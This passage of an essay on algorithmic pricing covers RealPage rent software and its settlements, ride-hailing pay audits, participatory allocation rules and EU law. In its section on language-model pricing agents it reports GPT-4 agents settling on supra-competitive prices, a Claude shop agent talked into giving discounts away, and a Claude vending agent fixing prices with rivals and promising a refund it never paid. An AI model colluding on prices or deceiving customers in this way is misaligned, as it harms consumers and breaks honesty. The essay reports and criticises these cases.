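Some clients openly accepted the consequences. Camden Property Trust's tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 after it adopted YieldStar, and its revenue grew by 7.4%. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had brought in $10 million. When ProPublica reminded him of this, he said it "sounds awful" and didn't reflect how Camden views renters today.

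RealPage told ProPublica that its software puts a building's own supply and demand ahead of competitors' rents, and that it lowers rents when demand falls. The second claim has some independent support. Calder-Wang and Kim, cited by Spann and colleagues, found that buildings using pricing software responded more strongly to both booms and busts than other buildings in the same market.

Donald Davidoff, who developed Lease Rent Options, a rival to RealPage's program, told ProPublica that he used public market data instead of a warehouse of competitors' private data, partly to avoid any suggestion of collusion. He and RealPage's designer made different choices on the same problem, at least partly because they weighed the risk of collusion differently. That is close to the test Kraemer and colleagues proposed for a value-laden algorithm. RealPage bought Davidoff's program in 2017.

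### What the lawsuits have changed

RealPage agreed in a November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents. It can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor and redesign features that limited price cuts. According to the law firm Reed Smith, landlords must now set their own limits for automatic acceptance, and the software must be able to go below the market range as easily as above it.

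RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the US Department of Justice (Fortune, 2025). The court approved the settlement on May 18, 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

Most of the money has come from landlords. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists about 40 settling companies, all of which deny wrongdoing. RealPage isn't on the list. Renters have until January 29, 2027, to file a claim.

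RealPage still faces other cases. Around the end of September 2026, a court refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a group of states, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The District of Columbia is also suing, but a judge has canceled the March 2027 trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

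These cases are about competition, not empathy or affordable housing. The federal settlement changes the software's data and some of its default settings, but a landlord can still set it to maximize revenue and refuse to bargain with a tenant who has lost a job.

### Language models that set prices

RealPage's engineers wrote the rent floor into the software. A company can now write a few sentences of instructions and give a pricing job to a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model's behavior then depends both on those instructions and on how its developer trained it, probably without tailoring it to any particular shop.

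In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pricing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in a simulated market. They told each agent to maximize its own long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, yet prices settled above the competitive level. They also found that agents told to avoid anything that would undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. A manager could easily write either instruction without realizing that it would affect what customers pay.

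A model's training can also work against the company using it. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model was supposed to make a profit, but employees persuaded it to give them discount codes. It also gave some items away and sold metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

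A later test had the opposite result. In February 2026, the company Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business run by Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model arranged prices with competing agents and promised a customer a refund that it didn't pay. The two tests used different models, instructions and settings, so they can't show how much each of these contributed to the difference in behavior. Both models are now old.

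### Whose instructions come first

AI developers publish rules for conflicts between the people a model serves. OpenAI's Model Spec generally puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business using the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes a similar order of trust, though not a strict one. Under the constitution, a business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against their basic interests, for example by having Claude deceive them in ways that harm them or help break consumer protection law.

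Suppose a hotel uses such a model to answer guests. The hotel could probably tell the model to discuss only the $120 rooms, but not to claim that no cheaper room exists when one is available for $90. The hotel still decides how much of the surplus a guest should keep, because a rule against lying doesn't determine that. The refund in the vending test shows that a model may fail to follow its developer's rules.

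These rules give the developer some influence over every business that uses its model, much as RealPage's defaults influenced many landlords at once. A developer can publish its rules for anyone to criticize, which is better than keeping a threshold hidden, but guests and tenants still have no vote on them.

### Who answers for the result

When something goes wrong, a supplier and its client can each say the other is responsible. RealPage said its software only suggested rents. After the price tests on Instacart became public, Instacart said retailers control the prices on its platform, while Target said it wasn't responsible for the prices there.

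Kirsten Martin, a scholar of business ethics, argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019) that a firm that develops an algorithm is responsible for the values in it and for how it divides a decision between people and software. She adds that if the design keeps users from taking responsibility, the designer must answer for the consequences.

Martin's account fits the relationship between RealPage and a property manager, who had to justify every rejected recommendation. It fits less well between RealPage and the landlord's executives, who could have refused to buy the software or switched off automatic acceptance. Some executives wanted to restrict their own staff. The account explains why a supplier can't escape blame by adding a reject button, but it isn't grounds for excusing a client that chose the product because its employees would seldom press that button.

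That is a reason to hold everyone along the chain responsible. When many people contribute to a harm, each can claim that their own part was too small to matter. Asking what each person could have changed helps answer that claim. RealPage could have removed the rent floor, and a landlord could have set a target for occupancy. A leasing agent who could do neither is much less responsible. The settlements divide the consequences roughly along these lines, since RealPage has to redesign its product while landlords pay renters.

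Some outcomes may not reflect anyone's values. Nobody at CarCorp seems to have believed that people with scores below 500 deserved fewer chances to buy a car, and nobody told the GPT-4 agents to keep prices high. But lack of intent is a weak excuse once someone has noticed the result. A seller that learns that one sentence in its instructions raises prices, and keeps the sentence, has chosen the higher prices. A seller that never checks has less of an excuse than one that checked and missed the problem.

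Holding designers responsible can also make them look like the natural people to decide what is fair. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, examined seven public statements on AI ethics issued between 2015 and 2018, including one from OpenAI. It found that the statements treated ethics mainly as a problem for technical and design experts and gave little sense that anyone might limit the technology. Under that approach, RealPage's engineers would design a fairer rent formula without asking tenants whether they want one company's software to price so many of the flats in their neighbourhood.

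## Whether a firm may decide such questions for its users

Suppose RealPage's engineers designed a rent formula that tenants considered fair. A tenant could be happy with the rent and still ask why a software company gets to decide what is fair in their city. That question is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision for other people, and is separate from whether the decision is good. In *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Ted Lechterman describes the two issues as "what the rules should be" and "who makes the rules."

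Whether a rule is good is a separate question from whether it was decided by a fair process. A landlord who caps rent increases at 3% a year may have a good rule, but can drop it next month without asking anyone. A tenants' association might hold a fair vote and choose a rule that keeps rents low for its members at the expense of newcomers.

### The case for the firm

A hotel owner paid for the building and loses money if it stands empty. Nobody else has a claim to the room, so the owner treats nobody unjustly by asking $120 for it. A guest who refuses is no worse off than if the hotel had never opened, and one who accepts has agreed to the price in a way that few people ever agree to a tax.

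Competition is a check on firms' decisions, because people who dislike one hotel's prices can book another. *Artefact design and societal worldview* describes something like evolution, in which groups of consumers support the products whose values are close to their own. Legislators who intervene can cut this process short and impose values that the society doesn't hold.

Markets also accommodate people with different values, whereas a law would have to set one rule for everyone. If one cinema offers student discounts and another charges everyone the same, customers who disagree about which is fair can each buy from the one they prefer.

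In Lechterman's democratic version of the argument, democratic control matters most for the basic structure of society, meaning the institutions that determine people's fundamental rights, duties and opportunities. If voters already control those institutions, firms, churches and clubs don't have to run themselves democratically. By this reasoning, the public has its say through laws on tax, discrimination and consumer protection, and the hotel can set its own prices within those laws.

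The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine* that a manager who spends shareholders' money on social goals is in effect imposing a tax that nobody voted for. A ride-hailing company that overcharged lawyers to subsidize cleaners would be doing something similar. This is a good reason not to assume that generous companies have a mandate. But it doesn't excuse companies from justifying profit maximization, since choosing that goal is also a value judgment.

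### Can people see the rule, and can they leave?

Customers can decide whether to buy by looking at the price, but to reward a company for its values they have to know the rule behind the price, and companies such as Uber often keep that rule secret. Public anger can discipline a company, as it did when Instacart dropped its price tests. But hundreds of volunteers had to compare their screens to reveal those tests, because no shopper could have noticed them alone.

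A tenant can't switch landlords as easily as a moviegoer can switch cinemas. Suppose moving costs $2,400. On a one-year lease, an equally good flat has to be more than $200 a month cheaper before moving saves the tenant money, so the landlord can overcharge by up to $200 a month without losing that tenant. Platforms are also hard to leave because, as Lechterman points out, they become more valuable as more people join. A driver who switches to a fairer app with few riders will probably earn less.

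Ride-hailing companies sometimes follow different rules, as DiDi's queues show, but the riders in Castillo's Houston study could choose only Uber. Competing landlords can use the same pricing software, so a tenant who dislikes the formula in one building may face the same one in the next. Competition also gives more weight to the values of people with more money, because a company loses more revenue when a richer customer leaves.

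Workers also differ in how easily they can leave. When the terms get worse, someone who drives a few hours a week can turn the app off more easily than someone who bought a car for the job and earns most of their income from one app. Castillo found that drivers who work long hours lose the most from surge pricing, and they may also be the least able to leave.

The case for letting a firm decide is therefore strong for a hotel in a city with many hotels or a seller of luxuries, but much weaker for a large landlord in a tight housing market or the only app that brings a driver enough work.

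### Lazar's argument that platforms govern

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that the freedom to leave wouldn't be enough even if leaving were easy. Lazar writes about software that connects people and shapes what they can do to each other, such as Uber, Airbnb and Amazon. Lazar defines governing as settling, putting into practice and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A ride-hailing company does this when it decides which riders and drivers to match, what a ride costs and which drivers to remove.

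Software can govern without issuing orders. If the app has no button for offering the cleaner a cheaper ride, the driver can't offer one. A law setting a minimum fare would have to be public, or drivers wouldn't know to obey it, and drivers who thought it unjust could break it and argue their case. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" of law, because they follow from how laws work. A posted price has a similar virtue, because a shop must show everyone the $120 price to sell at it. When a shop quotes each customer a personal price, its prices are no longer public unless someone deliberately makes them so.

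Lazar sets three tests for this kind of power: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, shows why the last test is separate. Lazar considers many of the board's decisions reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but thinks it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally.

Lazar has several replies to the claim that users consent by staying:

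- One person's refusal may change nothing. If enough riders leave the buses for an app, the bus service may shrink for someone who has never installed the app.
- Staying shows consent only if there is a reasonable alternative. A choice between two awful apps gives neither of them authority, and a bad company shouldn't gain authority because a rival has paid the cost of treating people well.
- An offer to "take it or leave it" gives people no say in the terms they share with others, even if many of them take it.

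Lazar makes the required justification depend on how much is at stake, how much of people's lives the power reaches and how few people control it. Otherwise, the objection that users have no say would apply equally to every corner shop. Lazar also accepts that platforms have less power than states, and distinguishes governing from mere influence, such as showing someone a targeted advertisement. A hotel pricing its own rooms seems closer to influence, while a platform that sets the terms between thousands of riders and drivers is clearly governing, so it has more to justify.

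Lazar is less convincing on regulation. One could argue that a company gets its authority from the democratic laws it follows. Lazar answers that platforms cross borders, and that people need a say in any power that plays a large part in their lives, even if a democratic state has licensed it. The point about borders is reasonable for a global social network. But if a city council sets taxi fares after public hearings, the city's riders and drivers have had a say, and it is hard to see why the taxi company would need a second mandate.

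### People who never became customers

*Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021) is mainly about technology companies that take on the work of governments. Taylor argues that a company able to act on a whole population should meet a standard of legitimacy closer to the one people apply to a state, rather than only having to obey the law and stick to its own mission.

Her clearest case is Cash Paymaster Services, which distributed welfare payments in South Africa. It used recipients' data to help its sister companies sell them products, with the cost deducted directly from the recipients' welfare accounts. Recipients had formally agreed to the use of their data, but they couldn't refuse and still get their money. Even after a court case exposed corrupt practices, the company kept its contract because stopping the payments would have hurt the people who relied on them.

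Taylor borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jean Hampton to explain what is wrong with this sort of agreement. People give convention consent when they go along with an authority because they see no reasonable alternative, and endorsement consent when they think it is morally justified. A rider who accepts a $40 fare at midnight has agreed to pay for that trip but may not endorse surge pricing, and the payment looks the same in the company's records either way.

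Taylor also argues that the two usual checks on companies do not cover every case. Governments mostly act when a company breaks the law, and only customers can take their business elsewhere. For example, hospitals and insurers bought the American hospital software that used cost to stand for illness, while the patients it ranked had no contract with its maker and could not choose a competing product.

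Most prices, such as a café's, don't meet Taylor's conditions for the thicker standard, which include sorting citizens for interventions on a whole population and having large effects on fundamental rights. A program that recommends rents for much of a city's housing comes closer to meeting them, although Taylor doesn't discuss such a program.

### Good rules and democratic approval

In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that a government policy can gain legitimacy in two ways, or through a mixture of both. One is that the policy is good and people have sound reasons to believe it is. The other is that people have approved it through a process such as voting or public debate. They add that the better the evidence that a policy is good, the less democratic approval it needs.

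Voters can approve a cruel or foolish policy, and for many decisions nobody has enough evidence to say which policy is best. Even when a policy is right, people must be able to see that it is, which they can't do if the formula is secret.

On this account, the less the evidence can settle a company's decision, the more it matters that the people affected have a say. There was good evidence for vaccinating hospital staff with the most patient contact first, so UCSF Medical Center had little need to hold a vote. But no amount of data can determine whether the last car should go to a lawyer who will pay $60 or a cleaner who needs it more.

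Rubel and colleagues also describe a test from the philosopher Philip Pettit, under which power is legitimate if people disappointed by a decision can regard the outcome as just tough luck. Someone who loses a public lottery for a flat can see it that way, but a tenant who suspects that a hidden profile raised their rent can't, even if the suspicion is wrong.

In *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, published in American Affairs, Matthew Crawford makes the stronger claim that decisions made by algorithm often can't win rational assent, because not even the people who wrote the algorithm can explain them. A judge, by contrast, has to write down reasons that others can dispute. This is a fair worry about some machine learning, but it doesn't fit the best-known cases in pricing and allocation. The problem there was that nobody had explained Stanford's vaccine formula to the medical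 residents or RealPage's rent floor to the tenants, though either explanation would have taken only a few sentences.

### Two replies on behalf of companies

Defenders of companies can point out that states also impose contested values, and never with the approval of everyone affected. A council that caps rents helps people who already have a flat, perhaps at the expense of people looking for one. People who voted against the cap are still bound by it, and foreign residents may have had no vote.

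But voters can remove a council. The British politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people, "And how can we get rid of you?", and Taylor adapts his questions for technology companies. Tenants can't vote out RealPage's directors. Their best hope is to persuade a legislature or court to act, which is slow but does limit the company's power.

The more practical reply is that no business could justify every price, since a supermarket may change thousands of them in a week. Critics can instead ask for a justification of the rule that sets the prices. A ride-hailing company could publish, perhaps on one page, what its system maximizes, which facts about people it uses, the highest multiplier it allows and when it switches surge pricing off. Competitors could use a detailed formula to predict each other's prices and avoid undercutting them, but the company could keep the exact formula private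 and still publish the objective and the limits.

### Leaving the choice to users

Kraemer and colleagues, who proposed the test for value-laden algorithms, advised designers to leave ethical choices to the software's users where possible, and otherwise to make the built-in choices easy to see. Leaving the choice to the user works for a heart scan, since the doctor can set the threshold with a particular patient in mind. But the user of pricing software is the hotel or landlord, so the seller would be making the ethical choices.

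Customers can make some choices individually, such as whether to wait longer for a cheaper ride. But when something is scarce, such as the last available car, they can't each choose their own rule for who gets it, so they need a way to choose one together.

### How a food charity's partners built its rule

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried to create one with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher picks an organization to receive it, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers could have more than 100 donations to place in a day and often chose whoever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations.

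Donors tended to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organization saved volunteers time but favored places that needed it less. A better rule had to balance distance against need. Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, donors, volunteers and people from recipient organizations. Of the 23 participants who started, 15 completed every individual session.

The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews about what made an allocation fair. The factors included travel time, the local poverty rate and how long an organization had gone without a donation. Participants chose which recipient should get the food in each of 40 to 50 imaginary pairs. Software then used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor.

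For example, suppose a model based on someone's choices adds two points for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtracts one for every 10 minutes of driving. A pantry 10 minutes away in an area with 30% poverty scores 6 − 1 = 5. A shelter 40 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty scores 10 − 4 = 6, so the model ranks the shelter higher.

Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose whether their rule or the model learned from their choices represented them better. *WeBuildAI* reports that, for 14 people judging 50 new pairs, the learned models matched an average of about 83% of their answers and the written rules about 78%. Ten of the 15 who finished chose the learned model. One man preferred his written rule because he thought policy should come from principles, although the rule matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%.

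The method affected the answers, so whoever designs the exercise has some influence over the values it produces. Many participants found comparing pairs emotional because it reminded them of real organizations, while one said that writing down scores felt "robotic."

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using a voting method called the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. A dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring organizations, with reasons, and makes the final decision.

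In tests on past donations, the new rule distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without hurting efficiency. Lee and colleagues also report that participants trusted the rule and considered it fair, and that building the models revealed inconsistencies in staff decisions. These results are encouraging, but a test on past donations can't show how recipients or volunteers would respond to the rule over several years.

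### Combining answers that conflict

All but one of the participants thought votes should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15% of the votes, more than three times as many as anyone from a recipient organization.

The weights and the voting method can both change who gets the food. Suppose the food could go to a distant shelter, a school program at a medium distance or a nearby pantry. Staff rank them in that order. Recipient organizations rank the school first, then the shelter, then the pantry. Volunteers and donors rank the pantry first, then the school, then the shelter.

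| How the votes count | Shelter | School | Pantry | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, participants' weights | 46 | 24 | 30 | Shelter |
| First choices, equal weight for each group | 25 | 25 | 50 | Pantry |
| Borda rule, participants' weights | 116 | 124 | 60 | School |
| Borda rule, equal weight for each group | 75 | 125 | 100 | School |

The Borda rule favors the compromise here, which many people would like, but someone who thinks the neediest should always come first could reasonably object. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of modest-sounding conditions. Participants can discuss which method to use, but choosing one still involves a value judgment.

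*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the Borda rule as one way for people who contribute parts of an AI system to govern it together, and raises the possibility of weighting decisions by how much each person contributed. At 412 Food Rescue, donors contributed all the food, but nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the fewest votes or tied them for the fewest. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its own systems were assembled and run centrally, so it did not test shared control.

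### Who takes part

The people who eat the donated food had no models of their own in the Pittsburgh vote, so staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked, and that the charity didn't have their contact details. Participants volunteered by answering an email, and all but one were white. The researchers acknowledged this and planned to recruit more people from minority groups.

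Official bodies make similar substitutions. Since 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software to score families' risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county held meetings with "key external stakeholders." *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that the stakeholders named in the county's official evaluation were the department's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No official document records that the designers considered the concerns affected families had raised with researchers.

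In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers brought together city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map how a municipal algorithm works and whom it affects. Ombudsmen are a sensible choice because they hear complaints from many residents and know how agencies work, but they speak for residents who may disagree with them.

The timing of consultation also matters. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) argue in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that the governance of new technology is often top-down and reactive, leaving marginalized communities with little power until after the harm is done. They drew lessons from Detroit's food sovereignty movement, in workshops where people anticipated how technology might affect it. If tenants are asked about a rent formula before a landlord buys the software, they have a chance to reject it, but after the purchase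 the discussion is usually limited to the settings.

Taking part also takes time. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without visible results lead to "participation fatigue." The Pittsburgh participants each spent several hours helping to set one charity's rule, for $10 an hour. Few people could do that for every app, landlord and shop they deal with, so it makes sense to save such effort for rules with high stakes. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that projects described as participatory had no shared set of principles, so an organization can easily apply the word to a survey it is free to ignore.

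### Allocating kidneys in public

The American rules for allocating donated kidneys came out of a much longer public process, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). A national transplant network writes the rules under a federal contract. Its committees include patients and donors' relatives as well as doctors, and it publishes proposals for public comment.

For about ten years, the network debated how to replace a system based largely on waiting time. An early proposal would have given much more weight to the extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant. It would have favored a 30-year-old expected to gain 15 years over a 60-year-old expected to gain 5, even if the older patient had waited much longer. The proposal would have saved more years of life in total, but many people objected that it was unfair to older patients. Federal officials also raised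 concerns about age discrimination when the network later proposed matching donors and patients by age.

The network settled on a compromise that took effect in December 2014. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20% of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant, while waiting time still counts heavily for the rest. The network also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis if a patient had joined the list later. That helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had referred them late.

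Patients didn't get a binding vote, and experts still did most of the work, but the public could see the proposals, the reasons for them and the forecasts of who would gain. Despite this openness, many hospitals for years estimated kidney function with a formula that made Black patients appear healthier than they were, which delayed their placement on the waiting list. The network banned race-based formulas in 2022 and in 2023 began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of affected patients.

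Ten years of debate is reasonable for a rule on allocating kidneys but far too long for a hotel's pricing rule. A hospital, a housing provider or a large platform could still copy the parts of that process that take only weeks, such as publishing a draft rule with a forecast of its effects and answering objections before adopting it.

### Why a profit-seeking firm would agree

412 Food Rescue had good reasons to share control. Its dispatchers were overworked, it wanted to distribute food more equally, and it depended on the goodwill of donors and volunteers. Participants were also dividing donated food, so they couldn't vote to take the charity's profit.

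If the three guests at the small hotel voted on the price, they would choose $40 or less, and the hotel would make no profit. But a company can share some decisions without giving up its profit. Suppose the hotel will accept any rule that earns it $150. It could earn that by charging everyone $90, or by charging the sales rep $100, the cyclist $90 and the student $80. The rep prefers the flat price and the student prefers the sliding one. Letting its regular guests choose between the two rules would reduce the hotel's profit only by the cost of asking them.

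Many allocation rules have little effect on what a company earns. A dental practice may earn the same whichever patient takes a canceled appointment, and a ride-hailing company with a fixed fare may not care which of two riders waits. Sharing such decisions with users could even help the company if people trust the rule more.

When profit is at stake, a company may offer users a vote that it is unlikely to lose. From 2009 to 2012, Facebook let users vote on some policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In the final vote, in December 2012, about 669,000 people voted and 88% of them opposed the changes, which included abolishing the votes. Turnout was below 0.1% of about a billion users, and Facebook went ahead. Most users may not have cared about the vote or noticed it, but requiring about 300 million voters made the outcome close to certain.

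Even a successful project can later lose much of its stakeholder participation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes the ranking tool that 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers have since adopted. The tool grew out of a partnership with researchers including Min Kyung Lee, who led the research on the Pittsburgh project. It removes organizations that are closed or can't accept the food, then favors those that are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Its description doesn't mention a vote by stakeholders. The participants had been able to give weight to poverty and access to food, but those considerations were dropped without anyone having to argue against them, because the data on local food insecurity don't cover every area where the platform operates.

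## How customers, workers and governments can challenge the system

People who had no say in a pricing rule can still challenge it. Researchers can gather evidence from outside, which may embarrass a company but doesn't oblige it to change anything. In some countries, a driver or customer can demand to see their own data and contest a decision about them. Lawmakers can go further and make companies disclose personalized prices, or can ban such prices.

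### How drivers audited Uber

British Uber drivers used to know the company's take rate, the share of each fare that it keeps, which was 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber began introducing what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, so Uber's share varies too. Uber also stopped showing drivers what each customer had paid, and it bars them from asking.

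*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data that drivers obtained through their legal right to a copy of the records a company holds about them. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers, and 258 drivers contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver typically received 40 to 45 files, none of which linked a customer's fare to the driver's payment for the same trip, so the researchers matched the two by time. Drivers also helped decide what to measure, including how long they wait for work.

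Uber drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available, as Britain's Supreme Court said in 2021 that working time should be counted. Uber pays only for time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a rider. By that measure, hourly pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

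Dividing the first measure by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed busy for 60% of their time, they would have earned about £21.54 an hour. Roughly four-fifths of the fall therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay while driving. Waiting costs Uber almost nothing, so the company has little reason to count it. But the waits may have grown because Uber recruited more drivers, as some drivers suspected, rather than because of the new pricing formula.

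### A steady average and a bigger cut

Uber's mean take rate stayed at 25% after the change, as the company had said. But its median take rate per driver rose from 25% to 29%, so Uber kept an average of more than 29% from about half of drivers. It took over 50% on some trips and lost money on others, where it paid the driver more than the rider paid.

Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares, so its share of the total money could rise even while the mean percentage stayed steady. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £50 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £21 of the £60, or 35%. Under the old fixed rate it would have kept £15.

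Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber kept £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips in 2023–24, up 38% from £8.47 in 2020–22. If these figures aren't adjusted for inflation, rising prices explain much of the increase, since British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods. The figures also leave out Uber's other costs.

Under the old formula, drivers benefited from higher fares because they got £3 of every £4 Uber added. Now the driver may get none of the increase, and in the study drivers earned less per minute on the trips where Uber's percentage was highest. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) also reports this pattern. It is better evidence of the system's values than the fall in hourly pay, because Uber chose to separate drivers' pay from the fare.

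### What the audit couldn't settle

Uber has about 100,000 drivers in Britain, and the 258 in the study had all signed up with a campaign group, so they may have had more complaints than most. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

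The study's claim that pay became unpredictable is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and scored how well they predicted pay in a later year, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. That drop seems to show that experience suddenly stopped helping drivers predict their pay, but a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new patterns.

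Uber told the trade publication TaxiPoint that it didn't recognize the figures (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). It said that its British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. The higher total doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. The weekly breakdown is an improvement, but Uber introduced it only around the end of 2024, and it doesn't show Uber's share of each trip.

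Uber also calculates its share differently. If a rider gets a £5 discount on a £20 fare and the driver gets £14, Binns and colleagues count Uber's share as £6, while Uber subtracts the discount and counts £1. They reason that Uber chose to give the discount, so the full fare shows what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Uber could fairly reply that it never received the £5.

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion about the American market in June 2025, estimating that Uber's take rate had risen from about 32% in 2022 to more than 42% by the end of 2024. American take rates aren't directly comparable with British ones, partly because in the United States Uber pays for expensive commercial insurance out of its share.

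Lawmakers can use the results of audits, though an audit alone can't force a company to change its formula. Binns and colleagues mention FairFare, an American project that pools drivers' records to estimate the share of fares that ride-hailing companies keep. FairFare influenced a Colorado law that requires these companies to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

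### The right to contest an automated decision

The Oxford audit relied on people's right to access their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Britain kept a version of the law after leaving the EU. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Companies can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly agreed. People affected by these decisions can demand an explanation and usually a human review.

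Drivers, mostly from Britain, tested these rights against Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with them on most points. Uber had blocked several drivers for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. It also held that drivers were entitled to an explanation of the software that assigned their rides and set their fares, and that the companies couldn't refuse simply by citing trade secrets.

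The drivers won but didn't immediately get their explanations. In October 2023 another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling in two drivers' cases.

Two rulings by the EU's highest court extend the same rights to customers. In 2023 it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a company that supplies scores can't always escape the rules by saying that the lender made the final choice. In 2025 it ruled on the case of a woman in Austria. A phone company had refused her a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough.

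These rights have less force against ordinary prices. A shopper who pays an extra euro for cereal because of their browsing history probably hasn't suffered a "significant" effect. European privacy regulators have said personalised prices could have such an effect if they are high enough to shut someone out of a product or service. The rights also cover only personal data, and a landlord who uses RealPage's software to price a flat from the building's vacancies and nearby rents may not be using any data about the tenant.

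Explaining a decision doesn't oblige a company to change what it pays or charges. If Uber told a driver that it offered £8 for a trip because other drivers nearby had accepted £8, it would explain the decision without making it fairer. A company can also satisfy the rule on automated decisions by adding a human reviewer with real authority, who may apply the same policy.

Collective claims can put more pressure on a company than individual ones. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange demanded that Uber stop using its dynamic pay system and threatened to bring a claim in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers if it didn't. Dutch law lets a foundation seek damages for a whole group. But that same month, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse data requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. Companies might use such a rule to block audits like the Oxford one.

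### The EU's law on platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive targets apps that organize work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into their own laws. The directive requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that significantly affect them, including systems that set the price of individual jobs. Platforms must disclose the main factors these systems use and how much each one matters. The rules on automated management also apply to people who are genuinely self-employed.

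Under the directive, a human must make any decision to close a worker's account, and platforms must regularly check how their systems affect workers. The directive also bans some data practices outright, including processing data about workers' emotional state, collecting data while they aren't working, and using their data to predict whether they will join a union. These bans apply even if the data would make the system more accurate or profitable.

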